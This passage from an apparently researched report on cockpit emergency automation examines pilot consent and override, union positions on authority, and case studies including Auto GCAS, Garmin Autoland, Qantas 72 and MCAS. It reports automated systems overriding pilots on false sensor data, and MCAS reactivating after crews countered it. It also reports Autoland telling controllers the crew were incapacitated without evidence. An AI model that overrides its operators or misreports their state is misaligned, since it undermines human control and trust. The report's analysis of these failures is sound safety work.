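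The assistant should therefore ask early and, as time passes, treat continued silence as evidence that the crew need help. For example, it could spend the first few minutes seeking consent, then announce that it will begin a descent in 30 seconds unless someone stops it. The descent also carries risks, such as mountains or other aircraft below, so the assistant would need to confirm that the way down was clear.

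Pilots are least able to give or refuse permission when they are startled, and they may not even notice that the machine has taken over. In the FOCUS trial, pilots could cancel automatic help on the tablet, but most of them ignored it.

A startled pilot may also override the automation by accident. Designers often let pilots override it by moving the controls, because this is quick and instinctive. But a startled pilot may pull on the controls by reflex, as the pilot flying Air France 447 may have done at first, and the machine then has to distinguish this from a deliberate override. Designers could require a longer or firmer pull, or a separate button, but any of these would slow down a pilot who had good reason to intervene.

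EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's planned role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For an emergency assistant, that means measuring whether startled pilots, not just alert test pilots, can find and use the override.

### How much authority the machine should have

Pilots' unions want every decision to stay with the pilot. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position of the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA, 2025), calls for AI to present only options, "never a fixed outcome". The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, then choose one or none and start any action. The pilot should also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

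ECA and IFALPA's best argument is that as long as pilots answer for the outcome, they need a matching degree of control. If pilots shared decisions with a machine, it might be unclear who was liable, and some might act to avoid blame rather than to get the best result. For example, a captain who had doubts about a recommended airport might go there anyway, because rejecting the advice would look worse at an inquiry than following it.

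The unions also argue that people can improvise when something happens that no designer foresaw. Outside the conditions it was designed for, an AI system may stop giving answers or make up a solution without warning. For this reason, the European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport, an independent decision-maker who can adapt when conditions change.

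The evidence supports much of this. Even the best language model tested in AeroCopilotBench often skipped required steps, and recommendations seemed to make some pilots in the Hamburg scenario overlook the traffic. The unions' rule would allow the version of HAIKU's re-routing assistant that offered three routes, but not the version that sometimes offered a single route, which pilots may have accepted just because it was offered.

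But the rule assumes a pilot who is able to choose. It does not help a startled pilot eight seconds from the ground, or one flying alone who has stopped responding. ECA and IFALPA also want AI to have no more authority than "any normal aircraft system", and some normal systems already act without the pilot's approval. The flight-control computers of an Airbus, for example, ordinarily limit how steeply a pilot can bank, whatever the pilot does with the stick. This principle would therefore permit more than the rule about options. In its comments to Halldale, ECA took a stricter position, warning against regulations that could seem to grant AI operational authority, "even limited". Taken literally, that would exclude Level 2, where the AI has partial authority by definition.

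Human factors researchers who favour adaptive automation object that any fixed division of work has to suit both a quiet cruise and the first minute of an emergency. If the machine does enough to cope with the emergency, it leaves the pilot with little to do for the rest of the flight. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the more a machine does, the more training people need for the rare moments when they have to take over. Adaptive automation steps in when a person becomes overloaded, or ideally just before, and otherwise leaves them to do the work and stay in practice.

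*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* cites FOCUS as an example and reports that it helped startled airline pilots quickly regain awareness and control in two simulations of a lightning strike. This account is more favourable than that of the five pilots in the published trial, who had doubts, but it reports no measurements or comparison group, so it can't settle whether FOCUS works. FOCUS also adapts only what the pilot sees and feels, which makes it better evidence for adaptive guidance than for adaptive control.

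Adaptive control also depends on pilots accepting the sensors. ECA and IFALPA want any monitoring of pilots' bodies to be voluntary. If a pilot can decline to wear a wristband, the aircraft must be able to divide authority safely without one, and airlines may reasonably ask what the adaptive version adds.

The case for automatic action is strongest when there is too little time for anyone to decide. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accepted automatic action for nuclear reactors, which can drop their control rods without waiting for an operator who might not react in time. On this view, insisting on consent in the last eight seconds guarantees that nothing happens, without preserving the pilot's authority. The people responsible can exercise their authority beforehand, when they have time to think, by agreeing on exactly when the machine may act. Airlines and regulators would approve the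 rule, and pilots would train with it so they would know what to expect.

Letting the machine take over works best if it can measure the threat directly, if one simple action is nearly always right, and if it waits until a capable pilot would already have acted. A fighter about to hit the ground meets these conditions, which is why systems such as the US Air Force's Auto GCAS can take over to prevent the crash. But a machine can't necessarily make a decision just because the pilot has too little time to make it. In the Hudson emergency, the chance to reach a runway lasted only about sixteen seconds, but the conditions were not met because the right action depended on whether the engines would recover, which an assistant could not have determined from any sensor on the aircraft.

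So the unions' rule makes sense for choosing a procedure or an airport, where the crew usually have minutes and the advice may be wrong in ways that only they can notice. It makes less sense in the last seconds before a collision that a simple, well-tested rule can prevent. The evidence on startle detection does not yet support taking the controls from a pilot because of their heart rate. An assistant could still use heart rate to decide how loudly to warn the pilot or when to alert a colleague.

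### Giving control back

The machine eventually has to return control unless it lands the aircraft. Pilots normally hand over control aloud, with one announcing "you have control" and the other replying "I have control". Even between people, this exchange can fail under stress, as it did when the French Bee copilot intervened without announcing it near Orly.

A pilot could be mistaken about whether the machine is flying in two ways. If the pilot thinks the machine is flying when it has disengaged, nobody corrects the aircraft as it drifts off its path. If the pilot doesn't realise that the machine has taken over, their control inputs may conflict, for instance when the pilot pulls up while the machine lowers the nose to recover from a stall. This conflict is especially likely when the pilot is startled, because they may have missed the announcement that the machine was taking over and still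 be pulling.

Automation may also hand over control suddenly when it can no longer handle the situation, as the autopilot of Air France 447 did. An assistant that had taken over from a startled pilot could do the same if it reached its limits, surprising the pilot a second time. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* warns that people working with AI may alternate between having too little to do and far too much, especially if the AI suddenly stops functioning.

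A planned return of control could use the four functions in order. The machine would first hold the aircraft steady and describe its state in a few words, such as "level at five thousand feet, left engine failed". Once the pilot understood this, they could decide where to go while the machine kept flying. The machine could then prompt them to read out the speed and altitude before they took the controls. This takes a few seconds and would show whether they had at least looked at the right instruments. If they didn't answer, the machine would keep flying.

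The pilot also needs a way to take over immediately, in case the machine is steering towards a mountain. That brings back the risk of an accidental override, and guarding against it would delay deliberate ones. Designers can't eliminate both the risk and the delay, but they can measure them in a simulator by counting how often startled pilots disconnect a machine that is flying correctly and timing how long other pilots take to stop one that isn't. In a two-pilot aircraft, the machine also has to make clear which pilot is getting the controls, or each may assume the other has them.

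## Systems that already take control in an emergency

Several systems already in use can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The US Air Force's Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) stops fighters from hitting the ground, and Garmin's Autoland lands small aircraft whose pilots have stopped flying them. Airbus airliners have protections that lower the nose before the wing stalls. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people.

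All four show how pilots cope when a machine acts on its own, and what can happen when it acts on false information. They are mainly rule-based, so they can't tell us whether a learned assistant would make good decisions.

### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, fixate on a target, or have too much to do. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, such crashes are the most common cause of aircraft losses and deaths in fighters. The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin to prevent them.

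The software takes the aircraft's position from GPS and compares its projected path with a stored terrain map. It calculates whether the aircraft could still climb clear of the terrain, and starts a recovery only just before that becomes impossible. It then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

A simplified, invented example shows how late this can be. A fighter is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. It needs one second to roll upright, and then pulls up with a net acceleration of four times gravity, or 39.2 metres per second squared. The height it needs is:

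(descent rate × roll time) + (speed² ÷ acceleration) × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

= (100 × 1) + (200² ÷ 39.2) × (1 − 0.866) = 237 metres

The recovery has to begin 237 metres above the ground, about 2.4 seconds before the aircraft would hit it. A real system would add a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position. The startled pilot in the earlier consent example needed seven seconds to get over the startle, understand the situation and decide. A warning early enough for that pilot would have to come 700 metres higher. Fighter pilots often dive at that height on purpose, so they would soon learn to ignore the warning.

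The late trigger fits the developers' ranking of their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would lose trust in a system that interfered with normal flying or caused accidents of its own, and would want it switched off. The ranking also means accepting that the system will miss some crashes that it would have prevented if it triggered sooner.

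Pilots can override Auto GCAS, but they don't have to do anything to start the recovery, so it can work even when the pilot is unconscious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes an allied pilot who blacked out in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it.

Lockheed Martin announced in May 2020 that Auto GCAS had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s. The numbers presumably differ because one of the aircraft carried two people. Defence Blog reported the figures and said that more than 600 of the Air Force's F-16s had the system at the time. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes technicians at Holloman Air Force Base working on the system's components. The manufacturer's count is more than six years old and the system has remained in service, so the total may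 well be higher now.

When the pilot was unconscious, the system almost certainly prevented a crash. Saves involving a distracted pilot are less certain, because the pilot might have looked up in time. A count of saves also leaves out the recoveries that pilots didn't need and the crashes that the system failed to prevent, and both are needed to calculate how often the system activates correctly.

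### Garmin Autoland and the landing near Denver

Autoland has much more time to act than Auto GCAS, but it has far more to do. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, it also gives the passengers instructions for getting out. A pilot who recovers can take back control, normally by disconnecting the autopilot.

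The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020, for two single-engine turboprops and a small jet. By October 2026, it was in more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

Garmin's Autoland system had its first reported use in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) relays a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, that the pilots put on their oxygen masks, an emergency descent mode engaged automatically, and the pilots let Autoland continue.

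The software picked Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, based on distance and runway length. According to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, the software notified the tower of an automatic emergency landing on runway 30R in 19 minutes. The aircraft landed safely, and both pilots walked down the steps.

The operator's chief executive said that the pilots were conscious throughout and deliberately left Autoland engaged to reduce uncertainty, while staying ready to take over. The automatic radio message had reported that the crew were incapacitated, according to the news site Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, and early news stories repeated this.

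Garmin's statement, reprinted in AIN (2025), confirms the emergency activation and the successful landing but does not mention the crew's condition. The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), confirms that the aircraft lost communication with air traffic control and that the system "was activated". The FAA also said it was investigating. The account that both pilots were conscious therefore comes mainly from their employer. The photographs of them calmly leaving the aircraft support it but don't show their condition at 23,000 feet.

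If the account is right, the pilots had a veto and chose not to use it, though they had many minutes in which to stop the machine. Leaving it engaged was reasonable, because they could recover while it flew, and a pilot who has just been short of oxygen can't easily tell how well they are thinking.

The radio message to controllers is more worrying because it stated that the pilots were incapacitated, and Autoland had no direct evidence of this. In this case the mistake probably did little harm, since controllers would have cleared the way anyway. In another emergency, controllers who believed that nobody on board could fly might not try to pass on a warning about the runway. A message that the pilots were not responding would have been just as useful and easier to justify.

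*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded real-world activation as of October 2026, and that the system passed the test "with flying colors". The test was less demanding than the emergencies Autoland is designed for, because two pilots were watching and could have stepped in. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time could easily pass a single test. The case for trusting Autoland still depends mostly on Garmin's testing before the FAA certified it.

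### Airbus protections and Qantas Flight 72

Flight-envelope protection is part of an Airbus's normal flight controls, so pilots don't have to switch it on. It limits the bank angle and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the angle of attack gets too high, the flight-control computers lower the nose to prevent a stall, even if the pilot is pulling back on the stick. If enough sensors or computers fail, the controls revert to a simpler mode with fewer protections.

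On 7 October 2008 these protections injured at least 119 people on an aircraft that was nowhere near a stall. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending short bursts of false readings. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the autopilot disconnected, the crew received a stream of cautions and brief warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast, and two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped.

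The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect. The aircraft pitched down to 8.4 degrees, hard enough to throw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. It lost 690 feet before the captain brought it back to its previous altitude. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. Twelve people suffered serious injuries. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

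The aircraft's three air-data units should have protected it from a fault in any one of them. The computers normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, and compared all three to check for errors. If the angle from unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

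The software had a gap at the end of the 1.2 seconds, when it accepted the next reading without comparing it with the others. On Flight 72, one spike started the 1.2-second period and ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another spike was present just as the period ended. Unit 1 then gave an angle of 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave the true angle of 2.3, so the computers used:

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 = about 26 degrees

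This was high enough to trigger two protections, which together moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose) by 10 degrees. The computers worked as designed, but nobody had foreseen this pattern of errors. Airbus had introduced the gap in the software in the early 1990s, when it rewrote the relevant code to fix a problem found in flight tests.

The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely because the protections had limits. They had already used nearly all the elevator movement they could command. Spikes this short also could not have set off a dive just before landing, because one protection did not work at low speed and, below 500 feet, the other acted only after two seconds of high readings.

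It was also the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 in 100 million hours. Certification rules allowed a "hazardous" failure about that often. The system therefore met its safety target, but the failure still sent 39 people to hospital in addition to the 12 with serious injuries.

The crew could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit. They received no message to do so, and from what they knew about the aircraft, they had no reason to suspect that the false readings could affect the flight controls. Airbus issued a procedure for this failure within days. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, less than a quarter of the time the first crew had, and the aircraft did not dive.

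When a system takes control wrongly, the crew can lose trust in automation that still works. After the dives, the captain flew by hand for the rest of the flight. The second autopilot would have reduced his workload, but the ATSB found it understandable that the crew no longer trusted the aircraft's systems. Flying by hand also let him react faster if the nose dropped again.

Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that, according to ATSB (2011), incorrect data from any one unit can't affect it.

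### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in differently shaped housings, and Boeing found that these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

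MCAS, as Boeing first delivered it, could move the stabiliser when either of two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high reading, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop MCAS for good, they had to use two cutout switches between the seats and then trim the aircraft by hand.

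Boeing had not told the crews about MCAS. According to FLYING Magazine, the company left out specific training because it assumed pilots would easily recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving when it shouldn't.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses the preliminary accident reports to compare three flights that tested that assumption. On the first, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches. The captain switched the system back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he switched it off again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed.

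The next crew to fly the aircraft met the same fault on 29 October. They countered the first two nose-down movements with the trim switches and then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed against it each time but didn't fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

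In November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, which described the effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had a similar fault, with the two sensors' readings 59 degrees apart. After the second nose-down movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim briefly worked again, which suggests the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

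The Ethiopian crew therefore had a warning that the Lion Air crews did not, and they seem to have found the right switches, but that wasn't enough once the aircraft was badly out of trim. An override has to stop the automation and leave the pilot with an aircraft they can still control.

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

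| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the column | Neither accident crew started the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first movement |
| Pilots would immediately trim away the extra force | They did trim, but not always fully, and MCAS then acted again |
| Pilots would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | One Lion Air crew used the cutout switches after several movements and the Ethiopian crew after two, while the Lion Air accident crew kept trimming |

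FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and Boeing made the same assumptions for all its aircraft. It also tested them with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, not the sensor fault behind it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crews had to recognise several problems at once.

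The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts together would affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. They asked it to:

- make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany an unwanted control movement, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary
- require the same of other manufacturers, and notify foreign regulators
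- develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and then write them into the certification rules
- set standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent problem among many alerts, and then require such systems in airliners

The last of these is close to what the designers of diagnostic assistants want to build. The NTSB compared the two crashes with that of Air France 447, where the crew also could not connect a series of messages with the right procedure. A diagnostic assistant might have helped on the Lion Air flights by pointing out that the two sensors disagreed and that the stabiliser was moving by itself. To do that, it would have had to recognise that one of them was wrong rather than treat its reading as fact.

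### Comparing the four systems

The table compares Auto GCAS and Autoland with the Airbus protections and MCAS as they were at the time of the accidents.

| | Auto GCAS | Autoland | Airbus protections, 2008 | MCAS, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the trigger | GPS position and stored terrain map | Button press, lack of pilot input or loss of cabin pressure | Three air-data units, with a gap in the checks | One angle-of-attack sensor |
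| What the crew could understand | One simple manoeuvre with one purpose | Intentions announced, but crew wrongly reported as incapacitated | No indication that false data could move the controls | Nothing about MCAS before the first crash |
| How the crew could stop it | Override function | Taking back manual control | Not with the stick, but by switching off the faulty unit | Trim switches for five seconds, or cutout switches |
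| Time available | A few seconds | 19 minutes to landing | Two minutes of false warnings, then a sudden dive | More than six minutes on the Lion Air accident flight |

The records of Auto GCAS and the Airbus protections are not directly comparable. Auto GCAS is known for the crashes it prevented, but the stalls that Airbus protections have prevented are hard to count, because a pilot who pulls too hard and is saved by the protection may never report it. Flight 72 is known because a protection failed, but it does not show that Airbus aircraft would be safer without these protections.

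The crews who got into trouble also had more time than a fighter pilot about to hit the ground. The Lion Air crew had minutes and a pair of switches that worked, but did not know that a single hidden function was causing the movements. More time helps only if the crew can find out what the machine is doing and which control stops it.

When there are only seconds to act, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the system activates at the right time. Auto GCAS has an advantage because terrain doesn't move and the software can calculate a recovery path. Angle of attack is harder to rely on because it changes constantly and a false reading can look real. Designers can reduce the risk of acting on a false reading by comparing several sensors, as Airbus did, but they also have to check what happens when the comparison starts and stops.

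The crews recovered from several wrong nose-down movements by MCAS, but it was dangerous because it kept activating after they had countered it. A pilot's repeated opposition is evidence that the machine may be wrong, so a safer rule would be for it to stop after the first or second rejection unless independent data confirm the threat. This would occasionally switch off a system that was right when the pilot was confused. That risk would clearly have been worth taking for MCAS, whose only job was to improve the handling, but it might not be for Auto GCAS.

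### How far the lessons apply to learned assistants

The lesson about pilots' responses applies fully to AI assistants because it concerns the people in the cockpit, not the type of software. A test of an assistant's override should use startled pilots and include the fault that misled the assistant, with all the alerts that fault would set off. Only triggering a false takeover on an otherwise healthy aircraft would repeat the weakness of Boeing's test.

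Learned assistants also depend on the same sensors. The spikes on Flight 72 were labelled as valid when they reached several of the aircraft's systems, and an assistant reading that data would have received them too. A model trained on recordings of normal flights might never have seen such a pattern, and its response would be hard to predict. Engineers can add conventional checks that reject implausible readings before they reach the model, and can limit how far it can move the controls. The Airbus protections show the value of limits, but also that a check can have a gap that reviews, simulations and years of service don't reveal.

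Errors would probably be harder to find and fix in a learned system. The investigators of Flight 72 could show how two spikes 1.2 seconds apart produced the dive, and Airbus could rewrite the calculation. Engineers could reproduce a learned model's mistake by replaying the same data, but they might not find one rule that caused it. They could retrain the model on similar cases, but that might change how it behaved in others. Even Airbus introduced its error while fixing another, so a retrained assistant would need thorough retesting before it controlled an aircraft again.

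The good record of Auto GCAS is what applies least to a learned assistant that chooses among many actions, because Auto GCAS responds to one threat with one manoeuvre, using a rule that is easy to examine. A learned assistant might still work alongside a rule-based system. For example, it could propose a descent after a loss of cabin pressure, while a terrain check like the one in Auto GCAS blocked any path that led into a mountain. If the two disagreed, the pilots would need to know which one was in control.

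Experience in service will also come slowly. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one emergency in ten would take 29 successes in a row in independent emergencies, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. Autoland has had one recorded emergency in about six years. An assistant that learned from new data and changed its behaviour every few months would have to start the count again after each change, so nearly all the evidence for it would have to come from simulators.

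## Whether an assistant can stand in for the second pilot

When the French Bee copilot stopped responding near Orly, the captain, in the next seat, took control. FOCUS is designed for a pilot who flies alone, and aircraft manufacturers have proposed airline flights with only one pilot at the controls for some or all of the time. On those flights, an assistant would have to replace part of the crew.

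EASA distinguishes two versions of the idea. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one may rest during cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, there is only one pilot from take-off to landing. The first version would mainly affect long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* reports that Airbus and Dassault asked EASA to look into single-pilot flying, and that Airbus and Cathay Pacific aimed to have smaller crews on long flights by 2025. That date has passed, and EU rules still require two pilots on large airliners.

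### What the second pilot does in an emergency

The second pilot checks the other pilot's actions, shares the work, challenges mistakes, notices if the other pilot is unwell and takes control if necessary. Researchers and manufacturers have built machines that attempt each of these jobs.

| The second pilot's job | Best evidence that a machine can do it |
|---|---|
| Checking actions | Electronic checklists track completed steps, but they don't judge decisions such as where to land |
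| Sharing the work | The best language model in AeroCopilotBench fully completed 73 per cent of its runs, in simulated light aircraft |
| Challenging mistakes | In one of Arnold and colleagues' scenarios, 80 per cent of pilots who got unprompted warnings avoided a crash |
| Noticing an impaired colleague | A classifier told startle from normal activity with 89 per cent accuracy, in volunteers at a computer |
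| Taking control | Autoland has landed one aircraft in a real emergency, apparently with two conscious pilots watching |

These results come from five different systems, and none involved an airline pilot alone in a real emergency. A human second pilot also combines these jobs. For example, a pilot who notices the speed falling and asks about it, but gets no answer, learns both that the aircraft is slowing and that the person flying it is not responding.

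Two pilots continually correct each other's picture of the situation and steady each other under stress, which Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) call "social redundancy" in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*. The researchers think training could make up for some of what would be lost with a single pilot. They report that people did 64 per cent better in single-pilot scenarios when they gave an AI assistant carefully structured requests. That figure comes from earlier work by two of the researchers and compares average scores of 4.6 and 2.8. Because it compares two ways of asking an assistant for help, it can't show how an assistant compares with a second pilot. The method also depends on a startled pilot asking for help.

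### EASA's study of smaller crews

EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and its partners to find out whether smaller crews could be as safe as two pilots. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combine reviews of earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. For about 25 situations, from a radio call to a hijacking, they considered what would change if one pilot were resting. A rest period would last two to two and a half hours, with the autopilot on throughout.

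After an engine failure, the lone pilot has to identify the failed engine and carry out the procedure. Nobody is there to confirm the choice of lever and prevent a mistake like the TransAsia crew's. The pilot can wake their colleague, but people think poorly after waking. Earlier research suggests that this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues also point out that a lone pilot needs a different method for dealing with startle, since the existing ones rely partly on the other pilot. A pilot alone at the controls also can't leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours.

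Rutten and colleagues conclude that extended minimum-crew operations cannot currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The main obstacles are detecting an incapacitated pilot, replacing cross-checks, and dealing with sleep inertia. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the same conclusion about single-pilot operations.

The researchers found that the evidence is missing, partly because the manufacturers did not give them details of the systems under development. A better cockpit than the researchers could assess may already exist or be in development. But the manufacturers are proposing the change, so it is reasonable to expect them to provide the evidence.

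In one of the experiments, run in an A320 simulator, four-fifths of the crews reported high levels of fatigue during the quiet periods when one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire as well after a rest period as they did otherwise. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test the most dangerous case.

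### Alone with a double hydraulic failure

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the other experiment, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit to rest and the first officer flew on alone. In one scenario a passenger became steadily more ill. In the other, over the North Atlantic, one hydraulic system failed, the first officer called the captain back, and a second system failed as the captain sat down. The experimental procedure barred the captain from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia.

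All nine first officers worked through the failure procedures alone. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave their mental workload a median rating of 7.9, though two rated it 10 and two rated it 0. Pilots said the task would have been much harder in an older aircraft or without the autopilot. One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning. A colleague might have caught the mistake immediately, but a simple alert was enough here.

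Choosing an airport was harder to do alone. In the 18 flights, eight first officers diverted without waiting for the captain, and four of those choices changed after the captain was back on duty. One first officer had picked Lisbon, where an official notice had closed the better landing direction and the wind later closed the airport altogether. He noticed the mistake himself while explaining his decision to the captain. An assistant could provide some of that benefit by asking a lone pilot to state the reasons for a diversion aloud, even if it couldn't judge them. Several pilots asked for a system that would also suggest an airport as a second opinion. Zhang and colleagues' Hamburg scenario suggests this could be dangerous, because a lone pilot would have nobody to point out what the recommendation left out.

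The experiment also exposed a gap in authority, because the captain is responsible for the flight even while asleep, but the first officer at the controls may feel unable to make a major decision. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland while waiting for the captain to be allowed to take part, which moved the aircraft away from airports in Britain. Another said that a diversion "is not a SFO [senior first officer] decision" and that 15 minutes was a long time to wait. In the hydraulic scenario, six of the nine captains broke the rule by helping early. Pilots are unlikely to follow a rule in a real emergency if most of them break it in a simulator, so the airline would have to settle before the flight what the first officer may decide alone.

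Nine crews are too few to estimate how often such problems would occur, as Rutten and colleagues accept. The captains also waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar instead of sleeping, so they probably came back more alert than they would have from a bunk.

A NASA experiment published in 2017 compared two-pilot crews, reduced crews and single pilots in a moving airliner simulator. Flying alone significantly increased workload and lowered the pilots' ratings of safety and of their own performance, although they overcame the simulated failures in every arrangement. The experiment used the cockpit equipment of the time, so it shows what a pilot loses without a colleague but not how much of that an assistant could restore.

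Saunders and colleagues tested an assistant meant to fill that gap. It shared tasks with the pilot during engine failures and cases of incapacitation, and was designed to take on more as the pilot's workload rose. Four professional pilots flew six or eight scenarios each, with different combinations of visual, spoken and physical cues. They disliked the spoken commentary, mainly because it could drown out more important sounds and delay urgent tasks. The pilots who tried LeRAAT had asked for speech, so an assistant probably needs to speak, but only at suitable times. The study also found that current procedures didn't match the authority that the pilot and the assistant each needed to handle the emergency. It had only four pilots and no human colleague for comparison, so it is a source of design ideas and can't show that the assistant could replace a second pilot.

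### When the only pilot is incapacitated

Pilots seldom collapse at the controls, but milder impairment seems to be fairly common. In a survey for EASA's study, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*). At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would see it once or twice a year. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many of the cases were probably tiredness.

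The same report cites US accident records from the 1980s. Pilots became incapacitated on 32 charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot always landed safely. This contrast exaggerates the difference to expect today, because accident records are likely to miss lone pilots who recovered in time, and none of those aircraft had a system like Autoland.

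An assistant must detect that a pilot is impaired before it can help. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the standard for a machine to match. They found no single instrument that could measure every kind of impairment, and they expect pilots to reject sensors attached to the body, which would rule out the heart electrodes in Sharma and colleagues' startle detector.

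A simpler device, like those used on trains, asks the driver to respond at intervals. If incapacitation can begin at any moment, the average delay in detecting it is:

average delay = (time between prompts ÷ 2) + time allowed to respond

If the pilot had 15 seconds to respond, the device would need to prompt every 150 seconds to match the 90-second average. That is 60 prompts in a two-and-a-half-hour rest period, and a drowsy pilot might learn to answer them without really waking up. A cabin crew member who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to find an unconscious pilot, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

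Even a 90-second delay may be too long. Simons and colleagues (2025) warn that if a lone pilot loses consciousness in cruise, nobody may wake the resting pilot in time, which could be catastrophic. Before any airline flies with one pilot at the controls in cruise, they want reliable monitoring and automation that keeps the aircraft safe until the resting pilot takes over. Close to the ground, the monitoring would have to detect incapacitation almost immediately.

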